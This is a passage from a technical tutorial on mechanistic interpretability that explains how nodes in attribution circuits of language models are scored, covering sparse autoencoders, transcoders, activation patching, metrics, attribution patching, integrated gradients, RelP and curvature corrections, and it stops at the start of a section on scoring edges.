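# Scoring the importance of nodes and edges in attribution circuits, and reading diagrams shaded by importance

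## What an attribution circuit is and what its scores stand for

An attribution circuit is a graph of the parts of a neural network that an attribution method ranks as most responsible for an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks, build these graphs to explain particular behaviours of a language model, such as completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Each part in the graph has a score, and each connection between parts usually has one too. Diagrams often shade the parts by score so that the important ones stand out. How much a reader can conclude from the shading depends on what the score measures, which varies between papers even when their diagrams look similar.

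### The model as a graph

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and runs the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it:

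vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes every layer in this form. After the last layer, the model turns the sum into logits, one number for each token it could produce next, which determine each token's probability.

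Because the residual stream is a sum, we can split the input of any late component into the contributions of all the earlier ones and draw the model as a computation graph. In the coarsest version, which *MechRL* (2026) uses for the small model GPT-2, the nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from an earlier node to a later one that reads its output. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) defines edges as additive contributions to the residual stream, so an edge is one term of the sum, not a physical connection in the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) accordingly call edges "abstract objects" in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

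### Features in place of neurons

A graph of heads and MLPs is manageable, but each head or MLP does many unrelated jobs, so learning that the ninth MLP matters for an answer explains little. Splitting an MLP into neurons, the single coordinates of its activation, only partly helps, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron is active on several unrelated things. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) cites a neuron that is active on sentences about the meaning of songs, objects in containers, and historical dates. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

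The common remedy is to replace neurons with features: directions in the model's activations that are active on few inputs and that a person can often label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that finds such directions. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and rewrites it as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

where each v is a fixed direction (the feature), each f is the strength of that feature on the present input, and b is a constant. Training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct x closely while leaving most of the f at zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, which comes to 32,768 features for each activation of the small model Pythia-70M. They also asked people to rate how interpretable the results were, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged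 32.6 and random features 52.8, while the top-scoring features for a grammar task averaged 62.3. The raters were machine-learning researchers from one Slack channel, and even with such readers a score in the fifties means that plenty of features resist a label.

An SAE decomposes an activation at one point. It is much less useful for tracing how a feature before an MLP produces a feature after it, because each feature is a mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a wide layer of features of which few are active at a time, so it can replace the MLP in the graph. Its features seemed no harder to interpret than an SAE's. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each type, Dunefsky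 and colleagues judged 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the SAE's. A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, has features that read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

Neither device reconstructs the model exactly. The SAEs of Marks and colleagues leave between 1 and 15 percent of an activation's variance unexplained. Dropping the unexplained part of an activation would mean studying a different model, so both kinds of feature graph keep it as an error node. An error node has a score like any other node but no label, so a high score marks something important that nobody can yet identify. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error nodes badly disrupted the model.

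Researchers now dispute whether features are worth this trouble. Marks and colleagues needed around 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, but fewer than 100 feature and error nodes to explain most of it. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier work used the coordinates of the MLP's output. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinearity, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. With a better gradient method as well, about 200 neurons reproduced the agreement behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly, and a graph of neurons has no error nodes. This result is strong on circuit size but weaker on legibility. When Marks and colleagues tried to sort neurons by hand into relevant and irrelevant ones for a classification task, they could interpret essentially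 none of them and gave up. If those were mostly the kind of neurons that Arora and colleagues advise against, the attempt is worth repeating.

### The indirect effect

Once the nodes are settled, an analyst needs to know how much each one matters to the output. The basic experiment is activation patching. It needs two inputs and a metric, which is a single number computed from the model's output. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with the clean input "The teacher", the patch input "The teachers", and the metric

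m = log P("are") − log P("is")

The analyst runs the model on both inputs and stores the activations. Then the analyst runs it on "The teacher" once more, overwrites one node with the value it had on "The teachers", and lets the model compute everything after that node as usual. The indirect effect (IE) of the node is the resulting change in the metric:

IE = m(clean input with the node patched) − m(clean input)

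Suppose m is −3 on "The teacher", which makes "is" about twenty times as probable as "are". Patching one feature raises m to −1, which makes "is" less than three times as probable. The indirect effect is −1 − (−3) = +2, so the feature evidently held much of the information that the noun is singular. The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, where it means the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of noun and the intermediate variable is the node. The score covers every route from the node to the output, whether direct or through later nodes.

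The indirect effect measures a node's part in the difference between two inputs, so a node with the same activation on both scores exactly zero, however much it contributes to the output. A feature equally active on "teacher" and "teachers" would score zero, for example. Where no natural patch input exists, Marks and colleagues set the node's activation to zero, and the score then measures the effect of removing the node. Either way, an exact score requires one extra run of the model per node, so papers that score many nodes usually report gradient-based estimates.

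A score's sign depends on the order of subtraction between the clean and patched values and on the sign of the metric. Reversing only one of these flips every sign in the circuit. Marks and colleagues subtract the clean value from the patched one, and their metric is the patch input's verb minus the clean input's verb. A positive score therefore marks a node that helps the model get the clean input right, because without the node's clean value the metric moves towards the wrong verb. Arora and colleagues reverse both choices, taking the clean activation minus the patched one and the correct verb minus the incorrect one, so positive still means helpful. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), which ablates nodes on single inputs, also makes positive mean helpful, by defining its metric as the negative of the quantity to be explained.

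Hanna and Mueller's paper on garden-path sentences, which invite one reading but turn out to have another, shows how confusing signs can be. Its metric is the probability of continuations that fit the first reading minus the probability of those that fit the second. The paper gives the score as activation times gradient, which should be positive for features that promote the first reading. In the circuit diagram those features have negative scores, which is what patched minus clean would produce. A reader can check the sign convention in a signed circuit by finding a node whose role is obvious and seeing which sign it has.

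### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is the set of nodes and edges that remains after the analyst has thrown out the ones with low scores. Scores rank the parts one at a time, so they do not guarantee that the selected parts do the job together. Faithfulness is the usual check. The analyst ablates everything outside the circuit, which for Marks and colleagues means fixing each outside node at its average value over the dataset, and sees how much of the model's performance is left:

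faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average metric with only the circuit C intact, m(M) is the metric for the full model, and m(∅) is the metric with every node ablated. Suppose the right verb's logit exceeds the wrong verb's by 5 in the full model, by 1 in the fully ablated model, and by 4 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. We subtract m(∅) because a model with no information about the particular input may still give one verb a higher logit. Reversing the metric's sign leaves faithfulness unchanged, since the numerator and denominator both change sign.

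The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, although people often describe it as the percentage of behaviour explained. If the circuit alone preferred the right verb by 7 logits, its faithfulness would be 1.5, and the analyst would have left out nodes that reduce the preference. Hanna and Mueller report a faithfulness of 3.48 for a 65-feature circuit on one type of garden-path sentence, and 0.20 for a 155-feature circuit on another. They take both numbers as signs that important features are missing, and note that getting near 1 requires many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M. Circuits small enough to read tend to leave out important features. The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotate most closely, for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like *does*"), has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

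Papers also use "faithfulness" for different measurements, so two faithfulness figures are comparable only if the metric and the ablation match. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how adding a vector to a model's activations changes its refusals, the "empty" circuit is the model without steering, so the ratio gives the share of the steering effect that the circuit recovers. *MechRL* compares whole output distributions rather than the difference between two logits. Mueller and colleagues add that some researchers want the nodes that improve performance, while others want every node with a measurable effect, including those that harm performance. They also say that papers often search for circuits with one aim and evaluate them with the other.

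### Two families of circuit

Sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues introduced, usually describe a behaviour over many examples. Their nodes are SAE features and error nodes, taken from the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the original model. A node's score is its estimated indirect effect, averaged over clean and patch inputs that share a template, or over single inputs when the behaviour has no natural contrast. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause contains features that detect the subject's number, features that detect the start of the clause, and late features that promote a singular or plural verb. Circuits of attention heads and MLPs are largely similar but have coarser nodes, and the methods for them often score edges directly.

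*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which explain one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model for that prompt. Cross-layer transcoder features replace the MLPs, attention patterns and normalisation factors stay fixed at their values on the prompt, and error nodes add what the transcoder missed, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. (Without these corrections, the largest transcoder for their 18-layer test model led to the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.) The graph's nodes are features, input tokens, error nodes and candidate output tokens, and its edges are direct linear effects between nodes. In these graphs, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where their content came from. A node's score is its influence,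 which is the total unsigned strength of all its paths to the output.

An attribution graph doesn't use a patch input, and this affects which nodes can score high. Ameisen and colleagues give the model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". Their graph includes features that are active inside any acronym, and these push the model towards the answer. In a sparse feature circuit built from pairs of acronym prompts, the same features would be about equally active on both inputs and would score close to zero. Both results would be right, because the first score measures what a feature contributes on a single prompt, while the second measures the effect of the difference in its activation between two prompts.

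In both families, the analyst first decides what to measure, then scores the nodes and edges, selects the ones to keep, draws the result, and tests it by intervening on the model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also put intervention last in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for attribution graphs, and use it to verify an interpretation of the finished circuit. This test is particularly important for attribution graphs because the replacement model matches the original's output on the prompt by construction, but could produce that output through a different mechanism.

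## Choosing a metric and scoring nodes

An indirect effect depends on four choices that a diagram rarely shows: the metric, the value that replaces the node's activation, the run that receives the replacement, and how the analyst combines results across examples and token positions. Each choice can change how the nodes rank. Researchers have compared the options mostly on one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads that do this in GPT-2 small, so later researchers can compare a scoring method's results with a closely studied circuit.

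### The metric

The usual choice is the logit difference, here logit("Mary") − logit("John"). It equals the difference in log probability that Marks and colleagues use, because a log probability is a logit minus a normalising constant c, which is the same for both tokens:

log P("Mary") − log P("John") = (logit("Mary") − c) − (logit("John") − c)

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference because it cancels out components that don't affect the choice between the answers. A head that raises the logits of all names equally makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John, so its score is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give another reason to use it. The logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so a head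 that contributes +1 to the logit difference does so more or less regardless of what the other heads contribute.

Probability lacks this property. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability, so a probability score partly measures that baseline. Probability can also hide harmful nodes. GPT-2 small has two "negative" heads that lower the logit of the right name. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by copying clean activations into a run on a contrasting prompt, where the right name had an average probability of 0.03. Because a probability can't fall below zero, no head could score below −0.03. They counted a head as important if its score was at least two standard deviations from the average, which made the negative cut-off −0.027. One of the negative heads scored −0.022 and so was not counted, although it was detected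 with both logit difference and KL divergence. When a different contrasting prompt reduced the right name's probability to 0.0005, neither head met the cut-off for probability.

The metric also affects which token positions look important. For prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda compared the total MLP scores at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. The last token's total was 4.33 times the middle tokens' total when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. A reader who saw only the probability result would conclude that the model looks up the fact at the last subject token, but the logit difference result is much weaker evidence for this.

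The logit difference can mislead because it rises both when the right answer's logit goes up and when the wrong answer's logit goes down. On the contrasting prompt the model is usually confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model can reduce that confidence and look helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. The log probability of the right answer stops rising once the model is nearly certain. Accuracy changes only when one token overtakes another, so a node that contributes a fifth of the effect may score zero, or may receive the full score if its contribution happens to change which token ranks first.

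KL divergence is an option when a behaviour has no single right answer, because it compares the whole output distribution P with the distribution P_clean from the clean run:

KL = Σ P_clean(t) · log( P_clean(t) / P(t) ), summed over all tokens t

KL is zero when the clean and patched output distributions match and positive otherwise, so its gradient is zero at the clean run. Its derivative with respect to the logit of token t is P(t) − P_clean(t), which is zero for every token at that point. This makes KL useless for methods that take gradients there. Suppose a model with two possible outputs gives the right one a probability of 0.9, and patching a certain head reduces this to 0.5. KL rises from 0 to 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, but a gradient at the clean run estimates the effect of this head, and of every other node, as exactly 0. Using KL therefore requires exact patching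 or gradients taken at another point. Even with exact patching, changes to the clean run can only increase KL, so the scores don't separate helpful nodes from harmful ones.

### The replacement value

Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on the clean input, 4 on the patch input, and 3 on average over the dataset, and the metric falls by 0.5 for every unit of activation lost. Replacing the activation with its patch value lowers the metric by 0.5, replacing it with the mean lowers it by 1, and replacing it with zero lowers it by 2.5. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The first is the feature's contribution to the difference in the metric between the two inputs, the second is the effect of its activation being above average, and the third is the effect of removing the feature entirely.

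A patch input gives the most control, because the analyst decides what differs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian translation locates the parts that represent the language and may not affect the parts that recall facts. Small changes to the patch input can also affect the results. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" in IOI prompts with "Mary", patching by logit difference found one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they instead replaced the first mention of each name with a random name, almost every technique they tried found all three.

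When there is no natural patch input, the analyst has to choose between the mean and zero. Heimersheim and Nanda mildly prefer the mean because zero has no special meaning for the output of a head or an MLP. This objection is weaker for SAE features, since a feature at zero is inactive, as most features are on most inputs. Marks and colleagues also set error nodes to zero, which deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct and puts the model in a much less natural state.

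Older work often made a patch input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this breaks the mechanism under study. On clean IOI prompts, the name mover heads put 58 percent of their attention on the correct name, and on prompts with swapped names they do the same with the roles reversed. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 26 percent on one name and 21 percent on the other. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise also produced peaks two to five times as high as replacing the subject with a similar one. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever possible, which the attention figures support, though they do not call the noise results illusory.

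### Which run receives the patch

Marks and colleagues put the patch input's activation into the clean run and measure the damage. Zhang and Nanda instead put the clean activation into the run on the patch input (the "corrupted" run) and measure the recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures noising and denoising, and stress that they aren't symmetric. They illustrate this with two nodes, A and B, that feed a third. Let the metric be 1 when the model behaves correctly and 0 when it doesn't.

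| The behaviour needs | Noising: replace A in the clean run | Denoising: restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| either A or B | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

If the behaviour requires both node A and node B, noising finds each of them, but denoising finds neither because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. If either node is enough, noising finds neither because the other node still produces the behaviour. Noising therefore finds nodes that are necessary in the context of the clean run, while denoising finds nodes that are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Marks-type circuits are built by noising, so they can leave out redundant components.

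Denoising also favours late nodes, because an activation copied from the clean run contains the results of the earlier clean computation that fed into it. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that moves information from "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head alone does nothing because the neuron still lacks the clean "Peace". An analyst who relied on denoising would therefore include only the neuron in the circuit.

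### Combining examples and positions

Most circuits summarise many prompts, and averaging signed scores can hide a node whose effect changes direction between prompts. If patching a node raises the metric by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average score is zero. In *AtP*, a study of fast approximations to activation patching, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, which would give this node a score of 2. The resulting score has no sign. It also differs from the quantity they set out to estimate, the absolute value of the average effect, which would be zero here.

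Neither average distinguishes a node with a small effect on every example from one with a large effect on a few. A node that changes the metric by 4 on one example in twenty and has no effect on the rest gets an average of 0.2, the same as a node that changes it by 0.2 every time.

How to score a feature across token positions depends on whether the prompts share a template. When they do, Marks and colleagues treat a feature at the subject and the same feature at the verb as two nodes, and average each node's effect over the examples. Without a shared template, position 5 in one prompt doesn't correspond to position 5 in another, so they sum a feature's effects over all positions in each prompt, then average the sums over prompts. A feature with an effect of 0.5 at each of three positions then scores 1.5. A feature with +1.5 at one position and −1.5 at another scores zero, even though a template-based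 circuit would show it as two strong nodes. For a feature that is active on many tokens, the sum also tends to grow with prompt length. Scores from the two procedures are therefore on different scales, and the same threshold can admit different nodes.

### Attribution patching

Exact scoring takes one run per node, which soon becomes impractical. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one linear approximation.

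To derive it, treat the metric as a function of the node's activation a, with the rest of the input to the model as in the clean run. Close to the clean value, a function looks like its tangent:

m(a_patch) ≈ m(a_clean) + ∇m · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here ∇m is the gradient of the metric with respect to a, evaluated on the clean run. Moving m(a_clean) to the left gives the estimated indirect effect:

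IE ≈ ∇m · (a_patch − a_clean)

Both factors are single numbers for a feature and vectors for a head or an MLP, in which case the dot means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. For example, with the metric used earlier, log P("are") − log P("is"), a feature for singular nouns might have an activation of 3 on "The teacher" and 0.5 on "The teachers". If each extra unit of activation lowers the metric by 0.8, the estimate is −0.8 × (0.5 − 3) = +2.

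The method needs two forward passes, one on each input, to record every a_clean and a_patch. A single backward pass yields ∇m for every node, because backpropagation computes the gradient at each layer on its way to the input. These three passes are enough for any number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same approximation to edges with the same number of passes. When the replacement value is zero, the estimate becomes −∇m · a_clean, and the analyst can skip the forward pass on the patch input.

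Scoring SAE features this way can give every feature a gradient of zero if the code handles the reconstruction error incorrectly. The original model doesn't compute features, so the analyst has to insert them by rewriting an activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error. If the code computes the error as the activation minus the reconstruction and lets gradients pass through that subtraction, any change in a feature changes the reconstruction and the error by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when they differentiate with respect to features. They also pass the gradient around the SAE to earlier layers, so that those layers get the same gradients as in the original model. As a check, the gradient for a feature should equal the dot product of the gradient for the whole activation and the feature's direction.

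### Saturation and integrated gradients

A tangent is a poor guide when the function bends between the clean and the patch value. Consider a metric that depends on a node as follows, where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise:

m(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a)

This function rises with slope 1 until a reaches 1, then stays flat at 1. If the clean value is 2 and the patch value is 0, the true effect is m(0) − m(2) = 0 − 1 = −1. But the slope at a = 2 is 0, so attribution patching estimates 0 × (0 − 2) = 0, giving the node a score of 0 even though it controls the whole behaviour. Patching in the other direction overestimates the effect. The slope at a = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (2 − 0) = +2, twice the true recovery of +1.

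Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for attributing a network's output to its inputs, deals with this by averaging the gradient over N points between the two values:

IE ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇m(α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean), for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

With N = 10, the points are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The slope is 1 at the five points below 1 and 0 at the other five, using the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at its corner. The average slope is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, which equals the true effect.

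Marks and colleagues use this estimate with N = 10, but their equation 4 leaves out the division by N. As printed, the equation gives −10 in the example. The division is needed because the method is defined as an integral from 0 to 1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives this definition and notes that the attributions must add up to the change in the output, which only an average of gradients can satisfy. The omission is probably a slip in the printed formula, since Marks and colleagues report that their estimates track the exact effects closely. It doesn't change the ranking of the nodes, because it multiplies every score by N. But anyone who implements the printed equation and applies a published threshold such as 0.1 will keep far too many nodes.

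If one node moves along the path by itself, integrated gradients returns the true indirect effect with enough steps, because adding up the slope of a function between two points gives exactly the difference between its values there. In practice, analysts save time by processing many nodes together. Marks and colleagues point out that this works only for nodes that don't depend on one another, so the compute required grows with both N and the number of successive stages in the model. They describe the method as practical because their models are small. If the nodes of a layer all move along the path at once, their scores add up to the effect of patching the whole layer, but each score need not equal the effect of patching that node alone.

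The number of steps needed depends on how the scores will be used. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends between 20 and 300 for an error within 5 percent. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which uses the method to score edges, tried 2 to 50 steps on three tasks and found that circuits from 3 or more steps were about equally faithful, so it used 5. It also found that the scores did not approximate exact patching scores well. Rough scores may be good enough to select a circuit that works, but the shading in a diagram depends on each node's actual score.

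### Where attribution patching fails

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most features and error nodes. It underestimated the true effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients did significantly better. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, had reported problems in similar places in GPT-2 small. He argued that the first MLP works as an extension of the token embedding, and that patching the residual stream changes a large vector which then passes through a normalisation step, so the change is too big for a linear approximation. Early nodes also have more layers between them and the output, and thus more nonlinear steps that can make the approximation inaccurate.

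Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, meaning nodes with a large true effect and a small estimate, in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They found two causes. One is the saturation problem from the previous example, in the attention mechanism. A head computes a query at one position and a key at every position, and a function called softmax turns the products of queries and keys into attention weights between 0 and 1. When a weight is already close to 1, a small change in the query hardly affects it, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the query with its value on another prompt may still send the weight to 0. Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and to use the linear approximation only from there on:

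IE ≈ (patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · gradient with respect to the attention weights

This takes less computation than two forward passes for all queries and keys together. It also made the larger difference for attention nodes on the factual prompt that Kramár and colleagues plot in most detail.

The other cause is cancellation. A node may affect the output both directly and through later nodes, and the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of +0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate becomes 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true total. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.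 Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. Two neurons among the most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects.

AtP\* combines the two remedies. Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets of nodes, and AtP\* did better still. Both methods were only somewhat less effective when the clean and patch inputs were two unrelated snippets of text. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. GradDrop also averages absolute values, so AtP\* scores have no sign, and a diagram built on them can't show which nodes help and which hurt.

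### Changing the backward pass

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique for explaining classifiers. LRP hands the output back through the network layer by layer, with rules meant to keep the total constant, so that no layer creates or destroys credit. In a transformer, this amounts to running the model as usual and altering the derivatives of its nonlinear parts:

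- Normalisation divides a vector by its own spread. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
- The activation functions GELU and SiLU multiply their input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- Some MLPs multiply two signals together, and an ordinary gradient credits each of them with the full product. RelP gives each one half.

Ameisen and colleagues freeze the normalisation factors of their attribution graphs in the same way. The computation still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

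Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The figures below are correlations with the exact scores for five of the eight models they tested, rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Residual stream: attribution patching / RelP | Attention outputs: attribution patching / RelP | MLP outputs: attribution patching / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
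| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

The largest gap between the two methods is on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where RelP's correlation is 0.956 and attribution patching's is 0.006. In Gemma2-2B, attribution patching reaches 0.910 on the same kind of node, and in GPT-2 Small it is slightly ahead of RelP on attention outputs. The correlation also depends heavily on the largest values. The first MLP of GPT-2 has a large effect on nearly any task, and attribution patching estimates that effect badly, so a few bad estimates may explain much of the 0.006. RelP's advantage on MLP outputs and the residual stream nevertheless holds in all eight models, though all the results come from a single task. The results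 for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are more worrying, because RelP is better throughout but never exceeds 0.622.

RelP doesn't remove saturation either. A ReLU equals its input times a factor of 0 or 1, and freezing that factor gives the same slope as the ordinary gradient, so RelP would still score the node in the example above as 0. Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on real features by rebuilding the subject-verb agreement circuits of Pythia-70M with the SAEs of Marks and colleagues. The RelP circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps and took a fraction of the compute. However, someone has to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

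Papers that use RelP don't all patch in the same direction. Jafari and colleagues take the coefficient on the clean input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the propagation rules of Arora and colleagues but takes the coefficient on the corrupted input, which corresponds to denoising. Two circuits labelled "RelP" can therefore differ because one corresponds to noising and the other to denoising.

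### Measuring the curvature

A more recent approach is to estimate the error itself. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extend the tangent by one more term. With δ for the change a_patch − a_clean, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the metric (the Hessian), the error of attribution patching is

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder that shrinks with the cube of δ

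One extra backward pass gives the first term without writing out H. Adding it to the estimate corrects for curvature at the clean point. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path into several steps and correct at each one, much as integrated gradients does. They measure accuracy by the average error on the five nodes with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

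| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

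On IOI, the five-step correction usually removes most of the error. It takes as many backward passes as integrated gradients with 10 steps. With the number of passes equal, Zhang and Wang count seven ties and two wins for their method on nine tasks. They left out integrated gradients for the largest models because they estimate it would take about 25 GPU-days per task, assuming a separate path for every head. The one-step correction is risky. It more than doubles the error for Pythia-410M because the patch is too large for a single correction.

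The factual rows are harder to explain because integrated gradients still has an error of 40 percent after 10 steps, even though for a single node it becomes exact as the number of steps grows. Either 10 steps are far too few here, or something besides curvature along the path contributes to the measured error. The patch inputs may be part of the reason. Zhang and Wang swap names for IOI, but for factual recall they put a random word in the third position, the sort of unnatural input that Zhang and Nanda warn against.

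Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network after the patched node. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that earlier remedies, including AtP\*, are incomplete because they address only local curvature. This seems too strong. AtP\* recomputes attention weights exactly for queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax, and Zhang and Wang didn't test those nodes. GradDrop, the other half of AtP\*, addresses interactions in later layers. They also didn't compare their method with AtP\* or RelP, so their results don't show which of the three is most accurate.

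Both papers agree that an analyst who treats MLP neurons as nodes should use their values after the activation function. Kramár and colleagues chose these values because they make the metric closer to linear in the node. Zhang and Wang found that their correction had little to fix for these values, reducing the error by 2 to 7 percent, compared with 56 to 67 percent for values taken before the function.

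### Confirming the scores

Exact patching takes little compute for a small number of nodes, so Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to decide which nodes to patch first. The analyst sorts the nodes by the size of their estimates and runs activation patching on the top ones. This exposes inflated estimates, but it misses nodes whose estimates are wrongly close to zero, because the analyst never patches them.

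Kramár and colleagues check statistically for these missed nodes. They patch random subsets of the nodes outside the top group (for instance, those ranked below the top 1,024) and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given node with that of the subsets that don't. If the difference is small for every node, they can state with, say, 99 percent confidence that no missed node has an effect above a certain size. The check assumes that node effects roughly add up, an assumption that redundant components would violate.

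Zhang and Wang check each node's estimate with a reliability score, which divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate. A value near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. For example, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. Its reliability score is 1.32, and the correction moves it up to 12th. The score is less useful for screening all nodes. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all nodes, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

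Curvature at the clean point also doesn't help where the metric is completely flat. In the ReLU example, the slope and curvature at a = 2 are both zero, so the one-step correction leaves the estimate at 0. Zhang and Wang flag any node with an estimate of exactly zero, which would at least catch this one. Taking five steps along the path gives −0.8, close to the true −1. If an analyst has a particular reason to care about a node, a single run with activation patching measures its effect directly.

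## Scoring edges

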